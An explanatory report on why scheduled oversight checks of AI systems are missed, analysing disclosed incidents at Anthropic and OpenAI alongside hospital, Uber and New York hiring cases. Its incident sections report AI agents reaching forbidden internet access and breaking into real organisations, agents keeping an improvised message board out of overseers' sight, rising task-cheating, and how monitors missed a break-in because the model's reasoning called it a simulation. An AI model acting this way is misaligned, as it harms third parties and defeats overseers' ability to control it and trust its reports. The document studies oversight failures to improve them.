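# Missed safety checks on AI systems: why people omit planned oversight and what prevents it

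## What are scheduled checks on AI systems, and what counts as a lapse?

A scheduled check is a review, test, monitoring task or report on an AI system that is due at a set time or after a set event. Companies that develop AI models plan many such checks, as do the hospitals, employers and public bodies that use the models. Testing a system before release is not enough, because users find new ways to misuse it, developers attach new tools to it, and its accuracy can drift as the cases it handles change. But people do some checks late or carelessly, and omit others.

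Scheduled checks are one part of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into three layers. In real-time oversight, a person watches single outputs and can stop one before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. In systemic oversight, people review many outputs, often over days or weeks, which leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Most scheduled checks are systemic or compliance oversight. These are probably easier to put off or forget because no patient is waiting for an answer.

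### The main checks

Outsiders learn about these checks mostly from developers' own documents, which describe what a company plans to do and only sometimes what it did. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a good deal of this material. Six kinds of check recur in these documents.

- Transcript and log review. A transcript is the stored record of what an AI model wrote and did during a run, and reviewers look through transcripts for behaviour that should not have occurred. The quantities can be enormous. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. That search followed an incident and was not routine, but it gives the scale: a filter that removes 98% of the material still leaves far more than people can read, so they read samples, or whatever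 the software passes on. An earlier risk report by Anthropic, from February 2026, has a section on routine automatic monitoring of the company's internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent.

- Alert handling. Monitoring software raises an alert and someone has to find out what caused it. Anthropic (2026), on the page that records the history of its safety policy, describes a system it planned in 2024: a small, cheap model scans content, a stronger model examines anything suspicious, and cases that need judgement go to human reviewers. Here the check falls due whenever an alert arrives.

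- Repeat capability evaluations. These test what a model can do, for example whether it could help someone to make a biological weapon. Developers repeat them because better prompting and better tools can raise the result even when the model stays the same. Anthropic first worked to a three-month interval, and in October 2024 it extended this to six months after one round finished three days late, on the argument that a tight deadline makes for rushed tests.

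- Verification of a test environment before a run. In a cybersecurity evaluation a model attacks targets inside a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, and someone must confirm beforehand that the sandbox has no route to the real internet. Training environments need the same inspection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company kept some high-risk environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until staff could review them by hand.

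- Periodic risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers among other things how the company monitors its models' internal use and reviews changes to its code. Outsiders may then check the report itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it judged.

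- Bias and accuracy audits. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. For accuracy, Gaube and colleagues sketch a hospital where an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits the resulting decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift.

### Who sets the schedule

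The companies that train the most capable AI models largely set their own schedules for checking them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. The board receives a quarterly update on staff reports of possible noncompliance. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

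Other duties in the policy start from an event. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose risks significantly beyond those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. If the company never makes that determination, no deadline is set. The policy also calls for an internal review of its implementation "regularly" but gives no interval, so the review can never be overdue.

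In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic introduced its first in 2023. They welcome the Risk Reports but object that the arrangement still rests largely on self-reporting, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Under the policy, when Anthropic's practice departs from what a Risk Report described, the company must track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in a later Risk Report. A missed check can therefore become public some months afterwards, if the company considers it noteworthy.

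Legislators have begun to set schedules too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default interval is three months, but developers can still choose another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. Williams and Freund judge that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the information California expects. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, the same interval Anthropic chose for its outside review of procedure.

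Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the systems according to the provider's instructions, and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a general interval for checks; the interval comes from the provider's instructions or the organisation's own plan.

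These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An employer that neglects its monitoring before the relevant date may break its own rules or a contract but does not breach Article 26.

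### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

A blank in the log on the day a check was due can result from several kinds of failure. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a slip, the plan is right but attention fails during the action, as when an engineer means to open this week's log and opens last week's. In a lapse, the plan is also right, but the person forgets the action or one of its steps. In a mistake, the person correctly follows a plan that was wrong to begin with, such as reading only the transcripts that a filter has flagged, in the belief that the filter catches everything. In a violation, the person knowingly departs from a rule, though not necessarily with bad intent. Reason counted routine shortcuts that a whole workplace takes for granted as violations.

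Lapses are the hardest of these to observe because they leave no trace, whereas a slip often leaves one, such as the wrong file in the viewing history. Sometimes only the person who forgot can know about a lapse.

A lapse is an unintended failure to do something one meant to do. "Omission" is a broader term for any planned check or step that nobody did, whatever the reason. Investigators can establish an omission from logs, but to call it a lapse they also need to know what the person intended, and they usually have to ask.

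### Five ways a check goes missing

Reason's categories describe individuals. Organisations lose checks in some further ways, and the practical possibilities come to five.

1. Someone forgot it. The person intended to do the check and would have done it, given a nudge at the right time. This is a lapse in the strict sense.

2. Someone skipped it by choice. The engineer remembers the check and decides that a deadline comes first, or that thirty quiet weeks make the thirty-first reading unnecessary. If a rule requires the check, this is a violation. If the engineer has the authority to postpone it, it is an ordinary decision, and may even be the right one.

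3. Nobody had the task. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight "does not arise incidentally": an organisation has to designate people for it and train them. The people who do the work seem to want the same thing. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked the marks that an AI system had given to student tests. A clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks was one of the four needs that emerged. Where nobody holds the intention, no one's memory has failed, and the fault lies in the plan.

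4. Someone did it without attention. The participants in those workshops had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, which works out at under 15 seconds an answer. Many of them tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study collected experiences and was not designed to measure how many errors people missed, but it shows how easily a check can be possible on paper and hollow in practice. The log will still record it as done.

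5. People believed it was running when it was not. Software carries out many checks, and software can stop without anyone noticing. In the case behind The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting that turned off the blocking of dangerous content also turned off the logging of it. With no logging, an empty list of alerts looks exactly like a quiet month.

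Real cases can combine these failures. A check may lose its owner in a reorganisation, continue for a while because a former owner still remembers it, and then be missed in a busy week. Knowing which failure came first is still useful because the remedies differ. A calendar reminder may help someone who forgot, but it won't help if the task has no owner, and someone who has decided to skip the check will dismiss it.

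### The Friday transcripts

An engineer at an AI company might have the ordinary task of reading a sample of an AI agent's transcripts every Friday. (An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) The engineer has to form the intention to do this, retain it through the week, notice on Friday that it is time, read the transcripts, and record the result. This relies on what psychologists call prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intention at the right later time.

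People can miss a check because they never formed a clear intention to do it, rather than because they forgot. A team may agree at a meeting that the transcripts "should get a weekly look", with everyone assuming that someone else will do it. Or an engineer may accept the task without settling how many transcripts to read, how to choose them, and what time on Friday to finish by. The engineer then has to decide these details on the day, when there is least time to do so.

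The next stage is the retention interval, the time between forming an intention and the moment to act on it. Here it lasts about a week, and the engineer fills it with other work, which psychologists call the ongoing task. The engineer doesn't need to keep thinking about reading the transcripts, as long as the intention comes back, but may forget its details in the meantime. Because the check repeats every week, memories of different Fridays' readings are much alike, and the engineer may sincerely believe that this week's is already done.

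The intention to read the transcripts every Friday is time-based, and the engineer's screen may look the same when the time arrives. An event-based intention, such as reading them when the agent's weekly run ends, comes with a cue, which is anything a person perceives that brings the intention back to mind. In practice, the engineer may depend on a cue that nobody planned, such as the team's Friday lunch. If the team cancels lunch one week, the engineer may work through the afternoon without reading the transcripts.

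An engineer may remember the check and still not do it. With a release due in an hour, the engineer may postpone the reading until Monday or never do it. An engineer who does open the files may only skim them because the agent has behaved well for months. Even a careful reading misses this week's files if the script that draws the sample has broken and keeps supplying last week's.

An engineer can record a check wrongly in two ways. One is to read the transcripts and forget to log it, which looks like an omission, but at worst a colleague reads them again. The more serious error is to tick the box first and then get interrupted, so the log shows a reading that never took place. If the log holds only a tick, with no note of which transcripts the engineer read or what was in them, a manager or auditor relying on it later can't tell whether the engineer read carefully for an hour, skimmed for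 two minutes, or was interrupted and read nothing.

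## Which checks have AI developers reported missing?

Four disclosures, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, contain enough dates to reconstruct what the developer had planned, what its staff left undone and who eventually noticed. The delays range from three days to eleven months. Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies themselves, with some help from journalists and bloggers who read their reports. These are individual cases, so they can't show how often AI developers miss planned checks.

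### An evaluation three days late

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the first version of its safety policy and published its first review of how well it had followed the old one. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* mentions a few shortfalls, including a set of evaluations that staff finished three days after the scheduled three-month interval.

The policy itself contained a longer list. ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026), a page from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes that list, and two other items on it look more serious than the three days. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as keeping the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step before answering. In one subject area, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the old policy's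 sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to give warning while a model was still well short of the danger threshold.

Either fault can make a dangerous model look safer than it is, whereas very little is lost when a thorough test ends three days late. But lateness is easy to spot, while recognizing a weak prompt takes an expert. A company that reported only its missed dates would be disclosing the least informative of its failures.

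Anthropic found these shortfalls itself. Neither passage gives a reason for the delay, which could have resulted from a forgotten start date, a staff shortage, or a decision to finish the work properly.

### The evaluation transcripts

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability before release, often in environments that outside firms build. One of these firms, Irregular, supplied exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access. In some exercises they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and the models attacked real organisations.

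Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a timeline of how the company discovered the incidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

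The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been available for at least twelve weeks. Once people looked for it, they found it in about a day. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached before publishing had not noticed anything either.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular discovered before the run that the connection was open, and neither read enough of the output afterwards to see what had happened. Anthropic wrote that it could have found the problem sooner through careful validation of every internet route, live monitoring of the logs, or a more thorough review of transcripts and network logs by either company.

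A month later, Anthropic said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them perhaps in real time, but had usually run automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts. It also conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, so there was little else in place if the configuration was wrong.

Sampling can find common problems but often misses rare ones. Only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, were part of the incidents. Anthropic did not give the size of its samples, but a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Four of the six runs belonged to a single incident and the other two incidents consisted of one run each, so a random 10% sample would have included all three incidents less than once in 250 attempts. A reviewer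 who picks transcripts by risk would do better, if the reviewer knows which ones are risky.

A reviewer may also miss the problem in a transcript that was included in the sample. Anthropic later ran several of its newer monitors over the three incidents to see which would have caught them. Monitors that can block an action during a run caught them reliably. Monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the run missed one of the three, because the reasoning described the environment as a simulation and the actions were therefore classed as harmless. Human or automated reviewers would have needed to question the model's description of its environment, as well as read the transcripts.

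The timing is awkward for Anthropic, which had just put a great deal of work into this sort of problem. In early April its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and managers moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company also continued to build monitoring for the AI agents its staff use. Most teams met their targets by early summer, but Anthropic says the work missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". The people involved clearly cared about monitoring, but they had defined the task in a way that excluded the riskiest runs.

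The search that began on 23 July was incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there was so much material and it wanted to publish quickly, but the agent left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed this in August while assembling files to share with METR. In the omitted runs they found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. No one had examined the record of that attack for at least six months. The much wider search of 481 million transcripts came after this discovery and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

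This second omission is easy to overlook, but people who run reviews may learn more from it than from the first. The first search had produced real findings, which gave the impression that it had worked. Nobody seems to have checked the transcripts searched against a full list of existing transcripts until an outside organisation was about to receive them.

It is still unclear whether anyone saw warning signs earlier. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had observed unusual activity in these environments before 23 July, including unexpected outbound traffic. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company's response had not addressed the question. The answer matters because Anthropic lacked a check if nobody saw anything, but had one that failed at the last step if somebody saw something and let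 it pass.

Anthropic calls its review "proactive" and points out that it found the intrusions before the victims did. Anthropic also argues in its August report that its monitoring would reveal badly behaved models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi replied that the company had failed to notice three real break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Both descriptions are accurate, since Anthropic chose to search without a scheduled check prompting it.

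### The alerts at OpenAI

At OpenAI, people did receive warnings. The company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and over several weeks its agents misused internal systems and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, from which one can follow the human side:

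- Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board that agents had set up in a shared software store. The team also saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders investigated and correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
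- On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, another alert led responders to find that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, over two days, closed the weaknesses they knew of.
- On 7 July, cyber evaluations resumed. By the next day agents again had access to the internet.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the following day, but only as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was affected.
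- On 19 July, a new alert set off a further investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI staff connected it with Hugging Face's announcement, told Hugging Face and began to shut the evaluations down.

The decisive response on 19 July came about 54 days after the first observation and 22 days after the first alert. OpenAI had already done substantial work on 5 and 6 July, and staff had reported the weakness to the software's developer, but they seem to have treated it mainly as a flaw in one piece of software. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize at the time that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. Another team at the company had seen the board about six weeks earlier.

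The decision on 27 June is harder to judge. The responders had traced the activity to an evaluation designed to test hacking. They may have taken the suspicious traffic for a normal part of the test. That would explain why competent people looked at an accurate alert and let the run continue, though this is a guess. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The dates above are the ones that turned out to be important, but at the time the responders saw those signals among whatever other alerts they had that week.

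OpenAI had other evidence in its stored records. When it reviewed the models' written reasoning from past training runs, it found that attempts to cheat on tasks had risen over the runs that contributed to the incident. OpenAI also hadn't used its auto-review system, which checks agents' actions in its commercial products, during the evaluations. When it later ran the system on a set of the runs involved, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

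Anthropic similarly reports that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, but that it had left them off for testing. Both companies therefore watched their customers' use more closely than their own most hazardous experiments. They had a reason to leave off safeguards that block hacking, since these also prevent anyone from measuring how well a model can hack. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts a person, which can run without affecting the measurement.

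During the clean-up, OpenAI staff reported by 23 July that all work involving the family of research models was shut down. They later found one more saved version, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. As with Anthropic's missing transcripts, people had acted on a list they believed was complete.

### The filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The classifiers screened nothing on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models from May 2025, when the first models with this protection came out, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. The Next Web reports that the gap involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and thezvi, also drawing on the Risk Report, gives the same figures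 and cause.

A flag attached to traffic disabled both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic had meant the flag only for internal use. Afterwards, the only way to find the affected conversations was to search the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had less reason to trust the contractors than its own employees. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and according to the Risk Report, many of those vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less capable kind of attacker. Most of the contractors could also hold open-ended conversations with the models.

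After the discovery, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful ends.

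Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That is plausible, but people read only 92 transcripts, so confidence about the rest depends on how well Sonnet 5 sorted them. Anthropic also concluded that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The date of the discovery is less certain. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, on the French technology site Clubic, places it after the previous Risk Report, published in February. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, gives April 2026, which is consistent with when the gap ended. Neither article identifies the person or check that revealed the gap.

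The February report involved a different kind of missed check. Anthropic carried out its periodic review and published the result while the filter was off, but the company now acknowledges that the review "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since changed its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

In a separate failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. This included about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks, and contained it within 90 minutes. As with the evaluation transcripts, the company acted quickly once someone alerted it.

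### How the cases fit the five ways

In most of the disclosed cases, either people believed that a check was running when it was not, or nobody had the task.

| Case | Time before discovery or decisive action | What prompted it | Nearest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three-month evaluations, 2024 | Three days late | Anthropic's review of its own compliance | Unknown |
| Anthropic's evaluation transcripts | At least 12 weeks for the April incidents; at least six months for the January one | OpenAI's disclosure, then preparation of files for METR | People believed the environment was sealed; nobody had the task of reading most transcripts |
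| OpenAI's warnings | About 54 days from the first observation; 22 from the first alert | A further alert, then contact with Hugging Face | A wrong judgement; possibly nobody had the task of joining up the reports |
| Anthropic's biological classifiers | About 11 months | Not clear | People believed the filter was running |

The classifier case is the clearest example. People relied on a safeguard that was off for one large group of users. Someone would have had to test the filter itself, since a reminder to read the alerts would not have helped. They could, for instance, have sent a forbidden question through a contractor's account to see whether it got through.

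Before the runs, people at both companies held a false belief about the connection, and each company may have assumed that the other had verified it. After the runs, most of the unread transcripts went unread because the plan called for reviewing only a sample, so an employee who stopped after the sample had followed the plan. In James Reason's scheme, this is a mistake in planning rather than a lapse in carrying out the plan, and the remedy is a better plan.

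The OpenAI case is the weakest example of a missed check. On 27 June people received the alert, investigated it and reached a decision, so in one sense the check took place, but they made the wrong judgement. The observation in late May is closer to a check that nobody was responsible for. A team saw something important, and the people who needed the information apparently didn't get it. If nobody had a defined duty to pass on such observations, no individual omitted anything.

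None of the four cases was clearly a deliberate skip. In the closest example from the same disclosures, reviewers wrongly dismissed some of Anthropic's flagged training environments as false alarms.

None of the four is a documented case of an employee intending to do a check on a certain day and forgetting it, either. The causes the companies give are a misunderstanding, a misjudged alert, information that did not reach the right people, and a misapplied setting. The cause is unknown for the 2024 evaluations.

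Forgetting is not necessarily rare at AI companies, since lapses are so hard to observe. Incident reports also tend to hide them. Anthropic says it approached its July incidents in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for faults in the system and avoids blaming individuals. Companies have good reason to do this, since people who fear punishment hide their errors. But a company writing this way may report that "we did not verify the configuration" whether the engineer forgot, was too busy, or had never heard that it needed verifying. Although that is enough detail for most purposes, someone choosing between a reminder and a clearer assignment of duties needs to know which of these happened.

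### What the companies' own reports cannot show

The four public cases don't show how often developers miss checks, because nobody outside these companies knows how many scheduled checks they carried out on time in the same period or how many others they missed. Anthropic's searches suggest that there are other cases besides the public ones. When it reviewed recent internal evaluations in August, it found various other configuration faults in its test environments that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside those environments.

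These are also only the failures that somebody discovered, and luck played a large part in the discoveries. Anthropic searched its transcripts because a competitor had published an embarrassing report. It found the January incident because METR was about to receive the files, and it learned of the stolen key from an outsider. Without those events, the record for the summer of 2026 would look considerably better, even though the same checks were missing. Omissions that did no harm are even less likely to be discovered, because nobody has a reason to look for them.

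Companies also choose what to publish. Before releasing its August report, Anthropic gave a Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and had it review one section of the draft. The review, which Anthropic published, called the section candid overall. It also criticised the company for fully redacting an incident that it rated among the most informative about how the models behave, when Anthropic could have included a less detailed version. It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing two of them in more detail. An AI model's review of its own developer may not be independent, but Anthropic did redact an incident, and readers can't tell whether it involved a missed check.

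thezvi thought better of the company after reading the whole report, on the condition that it was not silently leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to tell the public about them. The same caution applies to comparisons between developers. Three of the four cases here are Anthropic's, and it would be easy to infer that Anthropic is the careless one. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that never searches its old transcripts will have no incidents to report from them.

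A developer's first account of an incident can also be wrong. In July Anthropic reported three incidents and wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By the time it published a fuller assessment, Anthropic had counted four incidents and withdrawn the strong claim about what the models believed. It said that wanting to publish quickly had limited its early analysis. A company can misread its models' reasons even with complete transcripts, so its first explanation of why its staff missed something, which it has no transcript to check against, deserves at least as much caution.

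An outside review is limited by the information the reviewer has. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on the report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review based only on a company's own report can find weak arguments, but it is unlikely to find a check that the company omitted and did not mention.

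METR's separate investigation of the four evaluation incidents has wider terms. Under an initial eight-week agreement, which the parties can extend, METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. METR can therefore ask staff whether anybody saw something odd before 23 July, as Casar did in writing, and also what the people responsible had meant to check, which logs don't record.

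## How often are checks missed where AI is in use in hospitals, vehicles and hiring?

There are some counts of missed checks at organisations that use AI, but only individual cases at the companies that develop it. The counts come from a national survey of American hospitals, a federal investigation of a fatal crash in 2018, and searches for documents that New York City employers have to publish. None of this evidence is experimental, and much of it is self-reported.

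An investigator may find no sign of a check because nobody did it, because no rule or plan required it, because the organisation did it but never published the result, or because someone did it but kept no record. In each of the three fields, it would be at least partly wrong to treat all of these cases as neglect.

### Hospitals

American hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to get worse or need follow-up care. According to MedTech Dive, about 79% of the hospitals that use such models get at least some of them from their electronic health records supplier. A model that did well on its developer's data may do worse on a particular hospital's patients, so the hospital needs to test it on its own records, which is called local evaluation (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

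Nong and colleagues (2025), writing in *Health Affairs*, used the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey to count how many hospitals had evaluated their predictive models locally. About 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had done a local evaluation for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, the lead author's institution.

The 44% in the *Health Affairs* analysis seems to count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for bias, so the other 56% probably includes hospitals that had tested some or few. Hospitals could answer that they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models, or that they didn't know. In the 2023 answers, 44% had tested all or most of their models for bias, another 29% had tested some or few, and about a quarter had tested none or didn't know.

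The 2024 survey was the first to ask about evaluation or monitoring after a model had gone into use, the activity closest to a scheduled check. Of hospitals with predictive models, 79% reported doing this for at least a few of them, including 58% that did so for all or most. A further 18% answered "don't know", leaving about 3% that said they monitored none.

For every hospital that knew nobody monitored its models, about six couldn't say whether anyone did. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, the hospital may have no monitoring, or a clinical department may be doing it without telling anyone. The answers don't show which, and unrecorded monitoring could be the more common case.

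A more basic limit is that the survey does not measure how often hospitals miss planned checks. Hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated, with no period specified. A hospital that tested a model once, three years ago, and meant to repeat the test every year could truthfully count that model as evaluated. The questions also do not establish which checks a hospital had planned, so the answers do not separate hospitals that skipped a planned bias test from those that never planned one, though the lack of such a plan may itself be a fault.

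The figures may also be too favourable. Only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024. The results are weighted to correct for differences such as size and location, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't reply because they had little to report. The hospitals that did reply were reporting on their own checks, and nobody inspected their records.

Differences between hospitals are probably more reliable than the totals, since most of these biases affect all hospitals. In 2024, 62% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models also evaluated them more often, according to the University of Minnesota account. A small hospital that bought its model may have nobody to test it, unlike a hospital with the staff to build one.

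### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee, the "vehicle operator", sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The crash is now eight years old and is weak evidence about today's cars, but it is unusually well documented because a camera inside the car was filming the operator.

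The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes an analysis of the operator's glances. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, and looked up again about one second before the impact.

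The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, usually because it has seemed reliable. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. But Uber banned phones at the wheel and covered the ban in training, so streaming a show was also a violation. Her lapse was different from that of an engineer who forgets a Friday review. The 34% figure covers one operator on one evening, so it doesn't show how much her colleagues looked away.

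Uber had two ways of noticing an inattentive operator, but it had weakened one and seldom used the other. Two people used to ride in each test car, one at the wheel and the other in the passenger seat, noting unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, after fitting a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which let it run more cars. The NTSB thought the second person's presence had also reminded operators of their own duties, although watching the operator had not been that person's main job.

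Uber told investigators that managers checked camera recordings at random to see whether operators followed the rules. But it also said that they did this infrequently and usually after someone had reported a possible violation, so most of the checks were not random. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at a recording of this operator before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

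Uber couldn't document how rarely managers checked the recordings of its operators, because managers kept a record only when they found a violation. From April 2017 to February 2018, the recordings revealed 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Phone use was nearly universal if managers had reviewed 20 operators to find those 18, but fairly unusual if they had reviewed several hundred. The NTSB had access to the company's documents and interviewed its staff, but nobody had recorded how many operators the managers had reviewed.

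The drug tests are a clearer example of people omitting a required check. Uber's policy required testing before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after a crash. The operator had never taken any of these tests. Her supervisor reached the scene immediately after the crash and could have requested one, but neither the supervisor nor anyone else in management did. The NTSB ruled out impairment of the operator as a factor in the crash, but it treated the missing tests as a sign that the company followed its own rules loosely. The report does not establish whether the supervisor forgot to request the test or decided not to.

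When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds. The system also sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. At the time, US federal guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the driver was reasonable. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires ordinary cars to have a system that warns a distracted driver, in new models from July 2024 and in every new car from July 2026.

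### Hiring in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 seems well suited to counting missed checks, because it requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites. Enforcement began in July 2023.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audits posted by 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants, which the law also requires, posted by 13.

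Many of these employers may not use such tools at all, and the law doesn't cover all those that do, so fewer than 95% may have broken it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies only where the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted considerations needs no audit. Employers also decide for themselves whether they are covered, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes this discretion as unfettered.

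The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. If only 30 did, 60% of them complied. If 200 did, the rate was 9%. The students could not tell from the employers' websites which number was closer to the truth. The absence of an audit therefore shows neither compliance nor a breach, which explains the study's title.

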